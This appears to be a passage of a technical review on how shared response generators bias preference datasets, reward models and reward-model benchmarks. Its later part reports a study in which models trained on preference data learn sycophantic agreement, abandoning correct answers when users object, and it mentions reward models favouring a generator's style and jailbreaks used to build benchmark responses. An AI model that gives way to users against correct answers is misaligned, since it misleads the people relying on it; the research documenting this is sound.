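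Several studies have run part of this test. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, kept the same four responses per prompt and had both a Skywork reward model and Llama 3.1 70B score them. Models trained on Llama's choices did 1.4 points better on average across benchmarks, but this measures performance, not style. Zhang, Milli and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the annotator and changed the responses in their test with PRISM's prompts.

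*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) comes close to a crossed design, although it studies hiring rather than preference data. Nine AI evaluators judged cover letters by the same several AI writers. All nine favoured letters that resembled the job advertisement and marked down letters with more paragraphs. These results are not nine independent confirmations, because the evaluators shared the same writers. If the weaker writers used more paragraphs, all nine evaluators could mark down their letters for other reasons, even if the number of paragraphs had no effect on the judgments.

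None of these studies has several annotators label several response pools and then measures the style preferences of the resulting reward models. Much of the material for such a study already exists. UltraFeedback and Tülu 3's data share many prompts but only one generator. A team could take those prompts, have two unrelated annotators each label both sets of responses, and train four reward models from the same base model. Repeating the training from a second base model would also test the base-model explanation.

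### Editing one feature and rescoring

Editing responses tests the reward model directly. The tester changes one feature of a response, leaves everything else alone, and compares the two scores. Since the content is the same, a consistent difference shows that the reward model itself responds to the feature, which no analysis of labels can show. But the test can't identify the source, because a reward model that favors lists would score them higher whether it learned to do so from its generators or from people. Finding the source requires applying the same edits to reward models that differ in only one respect, such as the generator pool.

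In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer3 and used simple rules to neutralise formatting, wordiness, tone and stock phrases in the chosen responses. The edits often changed the score gap considerably and sometimes reversed the preference. These reward models had Qwen bases, human labels and a different pool from the Skywork models, so sensitivity to surface features isn't limited to Skywork. However, the main measure doesn't record whether the gap grew or shrank, so it doesn't show that the two sets of reward models favour the same features.

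The method depends on the quality of the edits. Liu, Miao and colleagues warn that their edits may sometimes remove useful information or leave part of the feature in place. An instruction to make an answer longer and change nothing else is close to impossible to follow, because the extra words add content. The appendix of *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This may be a copying error, but if the team used that instruction to remove structure, the edited versions could still have contained lists.

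Tests on edited pairs can also give different results from tests on natural pairs. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, sorted the pairs in a benchmark by whether the better answer was the longer one. FsfairX, which was trained partly on UltraFeedback, picked the better answer 95% of the time when it was longer and 78% when it was shorter. GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model built on Gemma, scored about 90% and 89%, which suggests almost no length bias. Yet GRM is one of the four reward models that, on average, preferred the longer version of edited answers more often than people did. GRM may be the least biased of the four, or padding may affect it in a way that ordinary differences in length don't. Researchers who claim to have replicated a length bias should say which kind of test each study used.

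### Findings that recur across different pools

Agreement between some existing datasets is informative because their pools have so little in common, though it can't replace a crossed experiment. Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, controlling for length in each. The table shows how much the win rate changes, in percentage points, when a response has more formatting or is more direct. Signs are reversed where their description names the absence of a feature.

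| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Lists or other formatting | Direct or substantive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Many models | +19 | +5 |
| Community Alignment | One Llama model | +48 | +36 |
| Tülu 3 | 22 models, plus the one in training | +13 | +41 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Three Alpaca-style models | +12 | +9 |
| PRISM | 21 models | −5 | +44 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's models | No clear match | +14 |
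| Reddit | People | +4 | +31 |

The features differ somewhat from row to row, so the signs are more comparable than the sizes. In HH-RLHF, for example, the feature is giving a direct answer instead of expressing uncertainty or deflecting.

Direct responses are preferred in every dataset, even the Reddit data, where no language model wrote the responses, so shared generators can't explain this finding. It's also not very surprising, since people mostly want a response to answer the question.

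Formatted responses win in Community Alignment, where one model wrote every response, in PKU-SafeRLHF, where three similar models did, and in the large mixed pools. This is strong evidence that shared generators don't fully explain the preference for formatting. PRISM is the exception, probably because of its 50-word limit. The effect on Reddit is small and comes from a feature that combines lists with details and reasons. Generators may still inflate the effect in some datasets, as the Compar:IA results suggest.

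Other preferences reverse from one dataset to another. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs with the strongest contrast and found that voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer over a justified refusal. Jokes and an informal tone also help a response in Chatbot Arena but hurt it in PRISM. The split over refusals shows that no single preference about them holds for everyone. The annotators and their instructions are the most likely reason for it, but the pools and prompts differ too, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause.

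Findings about jargon and vagueness have much less support. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares people with reward models trained on one dataset and with three commercial judges. Reward models trained on an unrelated pool would be needed to show that the pattern extends further.

### How many independent results a repeated finding is worth

Suppose n datasets each give an estimate of the same preference. The estimates have the same error variance, s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

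(s²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent errors it would be s²/n. The n datasets are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five datasets with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

| Correlation between errors | Five datasets count as | Twenty datasets count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the errors of any two datasets have correlation ρ, adding more datasets can't raise the effective number of independent datasets above 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.6, that limit is about 1.7, so two datasets with uncorrelated errors provide more evidence than 20 datasets with that correlation.

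The difficulty is finding ρ. It isn't the pool overlap, because two pools with no models in common can still share the style of strong models. It isn't the similarity between two lists of gaps either, since datasets that both measure a real preference accurately will have similar gaps. What matters is how much of the error the datasets share. Suppose the shared generators shift every dataset's gap by the same unknown amount, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and each dataset also has its own error of 0.05. Then

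ρ = 0.06² / (0.06² + 0.05²) = 0.59

Neither number is known exactly, but generator propensities and win rates give a rough estimate of the first, and it's better to report the result for a range of ρ values than to assume ρ is zero. Collecting more pairs reduces each dataset's own error but not the shared error, so ρ rises. As a result, five very large datasets from one pool can count as fewer independent results than five small ones.

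## Checking whether the test benchmark uses the same generators

A benchmark can share generators with the training data, just as two training sets can. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on test pairs, meaning how often it scores the better response above the worse one. If the same generators produced the responses in the training and test pairs, a reward model can do well on both by recognising a generator's style.

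Suppose again that generator A beats generator B in 70% of training pairs. A reward model that detects only A's style will always pick A, so it will be right on 70% of held-out pairs from the same dataset. On a benchmark where A always supplies the good answer and B the bad one, it will score 100%. On a benchmark where A wrote both answers, it will score at chance.

The usual check for leaked test data looks for copied text, so it misses shared generators, which can answer new questions in the same style without copying anything. For example, in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a series of reward models from 26 million preference pairs. They removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, and later searched the responses for shorter runs as well.

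### Who wrote the test responses

Most published results come from four benchmarks. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which became the standard test. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) followed with Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has one part based on human votes and another on checkable answers. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can ignore style. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of the original prompts with unpublished ones from real users.

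| Benchmark | Size | Who wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, chat section | 358 pairs | GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B (100 pairs), Llama 2 70B Chat against Guanaco 13B (95), Tülu 2 DPO 70B against text-davinci-003 (95), various models (68) |
| PPE, human votes | 16,038 pairs | 20 chat models from Chatbot Arena, including five GPT-4 versions, three Claude 3 models and two Llama 3 models |
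| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-4o mini, with one model writing all 32 responses to a prompt |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 pairs | GPT-4o, except for 284 rejected responses from an uncensored Llama 3.1 8B |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | 20 models, plus some human writing |

RewardBench 2 uses a different pool for each subset. Most prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%.

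| RewardBench 2 subset | Prompts | Generators |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Tülu 3 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, Mistral 7B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Llama 3.1 70B, Tülu 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
| Maths | 183 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, two Qwen2.5 maths models, DeepSeekMath 7B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
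| Safety | 450 | Twelve models, from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B down to Qwen2 0.5B and a Mistral model with few safeguards |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Tülu 3 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o |
| Ties (several right answers) | 102 | The benchmark's builders, with help from AI models |

The risk is most obvious in RewardBench's chat section. In 290 of its 358 pairs, one named model always wrote the chosen response and another always wrote the rejected one. Liu, Yao and colleagues criticise benchmarks that pit a strong model against a weak one, because a reward model can pass by favouring the style of strong models.

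The 290 pairs and UltraFeedback share two models, Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 70B Chat, which gives a Jaccard index of 2/21 (10%) and a weighted overlap of 12% by exact model. By family the overlap is 71%, because Guanaco and Tülu 2 build on Llama models and the two OpenAI models belong with GPT. Both responses in all 290 pairs come from UltraFeedback families, so these pairs can't test a reward model outside the families it was trained on. FsfairX, which was trained partly on UltraFeedback, scored 99.4% on the chat section and 65.1% on a harder section built to fool judges. The responses within the chat pairs also differ a lot in quality, so the 99.4% neither proves nor rules out that FsfairX used a shortcut.

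The newer benchmarks overlap less with UltraFeedback's generators. RewardBench 2 shares only Llama 2 7B Chat with UltraFeedback. If every listed model has equal weight, the model-family overlap is 40% for RewardBench 2 and 22% for PPE's human votes (28% if Bard and Gemini count as one family). By contrast, Llama 3.1 70B generated 36% of the responses in Skywork-Reward 80K and is also in all five of the RewardBench 2 pools listed above.

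Overlap measures designed for two training sets can mislead when one of the sets is a benchmark. GPT-4o wrote 89% of RM-Bench's responses and is one of Tülu 3's 22 generators, yet the weighted overlap by exact model is only about 5%, because GPT-4o supplied so little of the training data. A more useful measure for a benchmark is the share of test responses that come from generators in the training pool. Even a share of 89% may be harmless, since GPT-4o usually wrote both responses in a pair, and recognising it then doesn't help a reward model choose between them.

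The exceptions are in the safety pairs. For requests that should be refused, GPT-4o wrote every refusal in RM-Bench and the uncensored Llama wrote every harmful answer. Most recent models refuse correctly, so Malik and colleagues needed less safe models and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to produce enough bad responses. In both benchmarks, which model wrote a response is therefore a clue to whether it's the right one.

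In other parts of RewardBench 2, generator identity seems to be a weak clue. For precise instruction following, one model wrote all four responses to each prompt. For factuality, Malik and colleagues compared sets of four responses from one model with sets from several models and found no clear difference in difficulty. If recognising generators had helped reward models much, the mixed sets should have been easier.

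RM-Bench measures the style shortcut more directly. GPT-4o rewrote each response in three styles: a short answer, a detailed plain-text answer and a detailed answer with formatting. The benchmark then compares every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one. One of the original Skywork reward models, built on Gemma 2 27B, was right 88.9% of the time when the right answer had the fancier style and 42.1% when the wrong one did. The best 8-billion-parameter model in the 2025 series, trained on the curated 26 million pairs, scored 97.0% and 86.5% on the same comparisons. So training data can remove most of this weakness, although we can't tell from this test whether the weakness came from generators or annotators.

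### Do reward models favour familiar models?

*CHARM* (2025) compared the average scores that five popular reward models gave to various chat models with those models' ratings on Chatbot Arena. The scores mostly rose with the ratings, but some chat models scored higher than their ratings justified, which *CHARM* calls model preference bias. The paper doesn't separate the possible sources of this bias, which include the reward model's base model and its training pairs.

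Malik and colleagues partly separated them. They trained reward models from several base models, including versions of Tülu 3, Llama 3.1 Instruct and Qwen2.5 Instruct, using preference data from Tülu 3, Skywork or both. They then collected responses to 977 chat prompts from eight language models and scored them with the reward models. Because reward models use different scales, they converted the scores to ranks within each prompt before averaging. The eight language models differ in quality, but that affects every reward model alike, so the relevant comparison is whether one group of reward models ranks a given language model's text, such as Qwen's, higher than the other groups do.

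Reward models built on Qwen ranked Qwen's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Llama and Tülu. Malik and colleagues describe this preference as slight but statistically significant, and show its size only in charts. It remained when they compared reward models trained on the same data, so it comes from the base model.

The training data had a separate effect: reward models trained on Tülu 3's data favoured Tülu's responses more than those trained on Skywork's data did. Malik and colleagues give two reasons. First, Tülu 3's data contains responses from an earlier stage of Tülu, which would be a shared-generator effect. Second, Ai2 used the same data to train Tülu with DPO, so Tülu learned to write what GPT-4o had labelled as better, and a reward model trained on those labels would score such responses highly. This second effect would occur even if Tülu had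 written none of the training responses. It may well be the larger of the two, because only about 7% of the pairs contain on-policy responses.

The subset scores are also evidence against a simple explanation based on familiar text. On all five of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter bases tested with both datasets, Tülu 3's data gave factuality scores 9 to 13 points higher than Skywork's, but Focus scores 7 to 22 points lower. Both Tülu 3 models wrote responses for both subsets, so familiarity with Tülu can't explain why Tülu 3's data did better on one and worse on the other. A likelier reason is that Skywork's mix includes OffsetBias, whose polished but faulty rejected responses resemble the off-topic ones in Focus.

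### What happens in reinforcement learning

A high benchmark score is only useful if the reward model helps train a better language model. Malik and colleagues tested this by training the same Tülu 3 8B model with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 across nine tasks.

| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Average after PPO |
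|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (nine reward models) | Tülu 3, or Tülu 3 and Skywork | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B (two) | Skywork only | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (three) | Tülu 3, or Tülu 3 and Skywork | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The other three reward models scored poorly, either by design or because of bad settings, and the models trained with them were poor too. Among the remaining reward models, those with the highest benchmark scores did worst in PPO.

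The last row rules out the explanation that reward models failed mainly because they didn't know the model that generated the text. One of the row's three reward models was trained on Tülu 3's data alone, with the same pairs and generators as several in the top row. It differed from those only in its base model, yet it still reached only 56.4. The Llama-based reward models were also the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 responses from the same Tülu model, so they could judge its text well.

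The middle row is harder to interpret. Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used in PPO. But Skywork's data also has different generators and annotators, so the experiment changed all three at once. Testing the effect of the generators alone would require a different pool of generators to respond to the Tülu 3 prompts, with GPT-4o labelling the responses as before.

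### One reward model for each public dataset

Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public preference datasets, using the same method each time, and scored them all on seven benchmarks. The benchmarks include the four above, with PPE's two parts counted separately. If shared generators strongly affect the scores, reward models trained on datasets with similar generator pools should show similar patterns of scores across the benchmarks.

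Three Magpie datasets fit that expectation. Their reward models averaged 67.0, 66.8 and 66.2, and scored 61.7%, 61.7% and 61.6% on PPE's human votes. A different Llama model wrote the responses in each dataset, so no two of them share the same exact generator.

To compare whole profiles, take the difference between two reward models on each benchmark, ignore the sign and average over all seven:

| Datasets compared | Average difference (points) |
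|---|---|
| Magpie Air and Magpie Pro | 0.6 |
| Magpie Llama 3.1 Pro and Magpie Air | 0.8 |
| Tülu 3 (8B mix) and OLMo 2 (7B mix) | 0.9 |
| Magpie Llama 3.1 Pro and Infinity-Preference | 0.9 |
| UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 (8B mix) | 1.3 |
| UltraFeedback and OLMo 2 (7B mix) | 2.0 |
| Magpie Llama 3.1 Pro and Magpie Ultra | 11.5 |

The three comparisons between UltraFeedback, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 fall in the same order as their family overlap (72%, 38% and 27%). That's suggestive, but Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 also share prompts and an annotator. The gaps are also small, and in a separate experiment by the same team, reward models trained on three similar samples of preference data differed by up to 0.6 points in average score.

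The reward models were trained the same way on every dataset, but the Magpie sets have at least three other things in common: Llama models generated the prompts, Llama models generated the responses, and ArmoRM scored the responses. Because each pair has only one generator, the similarity could come from how Llama's responses vary, from how ArmoRM scores them, or from both.

A Llama model also wrote the responses in Magpie Ultra, Argilla's version of Magpie, but the reward model trained on it averaged 55.5. A Llama generator and Magpie-style prompts therefore don't guarantee the Magpie profile, and how the builders formed and labelled the pairs probably matters more. Infinity-Preference comes from a different organisation but has nearly the same profile as the Magpie sets. A close match is a good reason to look up the generators, but it is weak evidence by itself that the datasets share them.

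The clearest case of a dataset benefiting from a similar benchmark is Chatbot Arena. A reward model trained on 100,000 Arena votes scored 69.4% on PPE's human votes, the highest of all the models trained on a single dataset. It averaged 60.4% on the other six benchmarks, and its overall average was among the lowest. PPE took its human votes from the same site, so the training and test data share a population of voters, a style of prompt and many generators. The 69.4% score shows that the reward model predicts Arena votes well, but it is not a general measure of quality.

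The models on a leaderboard can also be closely related. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data, so agreement among those 16 is weak evidence.

### UltraRM on other people's data

In 2023, by contrast, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model called UltraRM on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four human-labeled datasets that shared none of UltraFeedback's 17 generators. The test responses came from Anthropic's models, OpenAI's earlier systems and, in one dataset, people on Reddit.

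| Test set | UltraFeedback alone | With three human-labelled datasets added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI Summarization | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit) | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| **Average** | **66.8%** | **71.0%** |

An accuracy of 66.8% is well above chance, so UltraRM had learned something that carries over to unfamiliar writers. It is also near the ceiling for test sets like these, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues put at 60% to 70% because the people who labelled them often disagreed.

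The right-hand column suggests that this ceiling isn't firm. It also shows another advantage of training on data that matches the test. The three added datasets were the training portions of the first three test sets. Accuracy on those rose by 4 to 7 points, while accuracy on WebGPT, which wasn't added, rose by 0.1. UltraRM evidently learned about those particular datasets and almost nothing general from the extra data. Shared generators may explain the gain, but so may shared prompts or annotators, since each dataset has its own.

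Success on unfamiliar generators doesn't rule out a style shortcut either. If people on Reddit also tend to prefer longer answers, a reward model that favours length will do fairly well there.

### Rewriting the test responses

When no benchmark with different generators exists, testers can alter the responses in an existing one. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of rewriting to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. None of these changes should affect which response is better.

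In one test, Wu and colleagues found that reward models relied on a formatting cue tied to the source of the responses in RewardBench's 447 maths pairs. In every pair, the reference answer had its result in a LaTeX box, and the wrong answer, written by a language model, had its result under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. The maths hadn't changed, so at least some of the original accuracy came from the format. Reward models that still scored 73% after the swap had evidently learned some maths as well.

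Most of the other rewrites test general fragility. A reward model that Wu and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 dropped from 93.6% to 78.3% on chat pairs, averaged over all the rewrites that applied, but typos can confuse a reward model that hasn't learned any generator's style. Paraphrasing is more relevant, because one Llama model rewrote both responses, which brought their styles closer together. It lowered the chat score by only 5 points. This is only mildly reassuring, since paraphrasing did little to hide the generator in the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

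Wu and colleagues compared seven conventional reward models, and the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 rewrites. A lead of a point or two on RewardBench probably reflects noise and formatting, so it is a poor basis for choosing a reward model.

They also found that penalizing the reward model during training for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently roughly halved the average drop on chat, from 15.3 to 7.9 points. The penalty also lowered performance on the original pairs by 3 points.

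### Splitting the score by generator

A tester who knows which models generated the training and test responses can report more than a single accuracy figure. They can group the test pairs by whether both, one or neither of the generators are in the training pool, and give the accuracy and number of pairs for each group. They can do this by exact model and again by model family. Pairs in which one model wrote both responses need a separate row, because recognising that model can't help the reward model choose between them.

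PPE's human votes work well for this check because the data names both models in every pair. For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, seven of PPE's 20 models come from GPT or Llama families that are also in the training pool. If all match-ups are equally common, about 1,800 of the 16,038 pairs have two such models, 7,700 have one and 6,600 have none. In RewardBench's 290 fixed pairs, every pair would have at least one.

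The groups may differ in difficulty, so the split is best compared against a second reward model with the same base model, prompts and annotators, but a training pool that shares no generators with the benchmark. In this invented example, X is the reward model under test and Y is the comparison. The rows refer to X's training pool.

| Generators in X's pool | Test pairs | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
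| Both | 1,000 | 88% | 76% |
| One | 600 | 78% | 74% |
| Neither | 400 | 70% | 72% |
| **All** | **2,000** | **81.4%** | **74.6%** |

X scores 7 points higher than Y overall but has no lead on pairs from generators absent from X's training data. X scores 18 points higher on pairs from generators in its training data than on the other pairs. Y scores 4 points higher on those same pairs, although its training data includes none of the generators, so those pairs are probably a little easier. Subtracting Y's 4 points from X's 18 leaves an advantage of about 14 points from shared generators, with a standard error of roughly 3.6.

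Some of those 14 points could be legitimate, because X may have learned what its generators' mistakes look like. To find out, split the top row again by whether the generator that usually won in training also wrote the better response in the test. Suppose it did in 800 of the 1,000 pairs:

| Better response in the test | Test pairs | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the usual winner | 800 | 97% | 78% |
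| From the usual loser | 200 | 52% | 68% |

If X had learned to spot mistakes, it should beat Y in both rows. Instead, its accuracy is close to chance when the generator whose responses are usually preferred makes a mistake, as would be expected if X mostly judged responses by which generator wrote them.

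## Choosing generators for a new preference dataset

Researchers can't split a benchmark score by generator unless the dataset's builders recorded which generator wrote each response, and no analysis can fully correct for one model always winning. Both problems are easy to avoid before labelling starts. A team has to decide how many generators to use, which families they come from, which of them may fill the chosen role, and what to record.

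Most datasets get their responses in one of four ways: from a fixed pair of models, with the stronger model's response always marked as chosen; from a pool of many models, whose responses are then judged; from one model sampled repeatedly, as in the Magpie datasets; or from one model prompted for varied responses, as in Community Alignment. Most experiments that compare these designs train a language model with DPO, so they provide only indirect evidence about separate reward models.

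### The case for a fixed pair

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that two weak responses can improve a stronger model if one is better than the other. They call this difference in quality the delta. They hypothesize that for some natural pairs, training a model to prefer the chosen response over the rejected one takes the model beyond the quality of the chosen response, even though that response is no better than what the model can already write and training the model to imitate it doesn't help.

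The simplest test of the hypothesis defined utility as the number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 per response on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When both responses had three headings, the average barely changed, at 6.1. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that a style difference as small as one heading can ruin a model's formatting when it runs in the same direction in every pair.

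In a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but replaced its responses. Qwen2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen2.5 1.5B every rejected one, with no judge labelling the pairs. Training on these pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's own judged data, for which GPT-4o's labels cost about $10,000, raised it to 63.0. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, it preferred the larger model's response 80.5% of the time.

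Across all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, gains grew with the average quality gap between the paired models until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the trained model worse than it was before training.

A proof for logistic regression shows what the method relies on. Each model is a direction in space, and its quality is the cosine α of the angle between that direction and the correct one. Under some further conditions, the student improves if

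(α_chosen − α_rejected) · (1 − α_student²) > α_student · s

where s measures how closely the difference between the two teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so s is close to zero and a small quality gap is enough. Curci and colleagues accept that noise can swamp the quality signal, but argue that generators' habits are a systematic part of that noise.

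Ai2 used both designs for its next model family, Olmo 3. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that the dataset contained 125,000 fixed pairs, which prefer Qwen3-32B's response to Qwen3-0.6B's, 125,000 judged pairs, which GPT-4.1 chose from the responses of 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 first tried replacing OLMo 2's generators with better ones and gained nothing, probably because the new models were all so good that the pairs had too little contrast. Selecting pairs for contrast solved this. Fixed and judged pairs then improved different benchmarks, so the team combined them. Before filtering, both kinds favoured longer responses. The chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs and at least 564 tokens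 longer in a fifth of the fixed pairs.

### How many generators

Curci and colleagues ran a similar comparison, mostly on smaller models, and fixed pairs did much worse. The table shows the change in average benchmark score, in percentage points.

| Model trained | Judged pool | Fixed pairs (average of five) | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +4.80 | −0.14 | Not tested |
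| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

For OLMo 2 1B, the five pairs ranged from −0.88 to +0.67, so the poor average doesn't come from one bad choice of generators.

To build the last column, the team sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score. They paired responses from different tiers and always marked the higher tier's response as chosen. This method beat fixed pairs for three of the four models but scored well below the judged data. Most of the gain was on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where the three smaller models improved by 6 to 9 points. IFEval was also one of the benchmarks used to rank the generators, which may have helped.

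The nine-generator dataset is still partly a fixed-role design. Responses from the top tier are always chosen and those from the bottom tier are always rejected, so two thirds of the responses come from a generator with only one role. In a seven-generator version, no generator played both roles, and it did worse than the nine-generator version for three of the four models. This suggests that switching roles matters as well as the number of generators, although the two versions used mostly different generators. Nobody has run the same nine generators with a judge, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap the judge would close.

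Geng and colleagues got very different results, with gains of 5.0 points from fixed pairs and 4.8 from judged data. Model size and the choice of pair may help explain the difference. They also trained an OLMo 2 model, but theirs was larger, at 7 billion parameters, and they used a Qwen2.5 pair that Curci and colleagues didn't test. Fixed pairs are also sensitive to training settings. Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ often caused severe damage with fixed pairs, and they had to search much lower rates to test that data fairly. Results from a fixed pair at a single learning rate may therefore reflect the learning rate more than the pair.

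### Choosing which responses to compare

A large pool of generators offers far more possible response pairs than anyone can label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of choosing which pairs to label. Thirty open models from 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, responded to UltraFeedback's prompts. A small predictor estimates each response's score and the uncertainty of that estimate. A rule then selects two responses, a large Qwen model labels them, and the predictor trains on the result before the next batch.

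The two new rules, DeltaUCB and DRTS, are designed to select response pairs with wide quality gaps. DeltaUCB selects the pair in which one response has the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the other. DRTS makes two random draws of plausible scores, then pairs the best response from one draw with the worst from the other. The table shows gains in points over the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, which was trained once with DPO and once as a reward model.

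| How the pair is selected | Responses labelled per prompt | DPO, four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Best of four against a random other (UltraFeedback's method) | 4 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| Best and worst of 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

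The fixed pair is the best option for DPO and by far the worst for a reward model. Much of its DPO gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, but without that benchmark it still gains 7.7 points, compared with 3.6 for random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues therefore agree with Geng and colleagues on DPO. The fixed pair's advantage disappeared with two related training methods, IPO and SimPO.

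Melikidze and colleagues attribute the fixed-pair reward model's poor score to a lack of diversity, but a shared-generator effect could also contribute. That reward model was trained only on Qwen3 text, while RewardBench 2 contains many responses from Llama, Tülu and Qwen2.5 models, all families in the 30-model pool. Testing on responses from model families absent from every training set would separate the two explanations.

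Selecting which response pairs to label reduces the number of labels needed. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB, DPO produced better models than with 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on a full dataset without selection. Selection doesn't reduce the computation needed to generate responses, since all 30 models still answered every prompt. For reward models, random pairs are only 6 points behind DeltaUCB, so they are a reasonable default.

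A rule that favors pairs with wide quality gaps may keep matching strong generators with weak ones, and over time the strong ones could supply mostly preferred responses and the weak ones mostly rejected responses. Anyone using such a rule should count each generator's wins as the labels come in.

### Which families

A generator can pass on habits that no one would notice in its responses. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model they tested answered correctly. They followed each answer with one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

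For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. With only the fixed Qwen3 pairs it reached 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones, it fell to 0.6%. They then trained on 15 fixed pairs from three families and predicted the student's rate from

ln(s_chosen / s_rejected)

where s is each generator's own rate of sycophantic agreement. This one number accounted for 76% of the variation. Qwen3-32B gives way 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so that pair scores 3.1.

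The data contains almost no examples of the habit. Only 4% of Olmo 3's preference examples have more than one turn, and Blank and colleagues found none in which a model gave in to a mistaken objection. A language model judged that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a stance in the prompt, so counting such responses would have shown no problem, or a slight bias against agreement. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples didn't help.

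Larger models also tend to be more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect a gap in size or ability. The students all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the team didn't train separate reward models. Still, it is worth testing the generators themselves, not just their responses to the dataset's prompts, because doing so takes little effort. The judged half of Olmo 3's data raised the rate less than half as much as the full dataset, probably because its chosen responses came from many models. But if most strong models share a habit, the pool needs at least one strong model without it.

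Including model families in several sizes, as UltraFeedback does, helps separate style from quality. It also protects against the problem Ai2 had, where all the generators were too good.

### Who fills the chosen role

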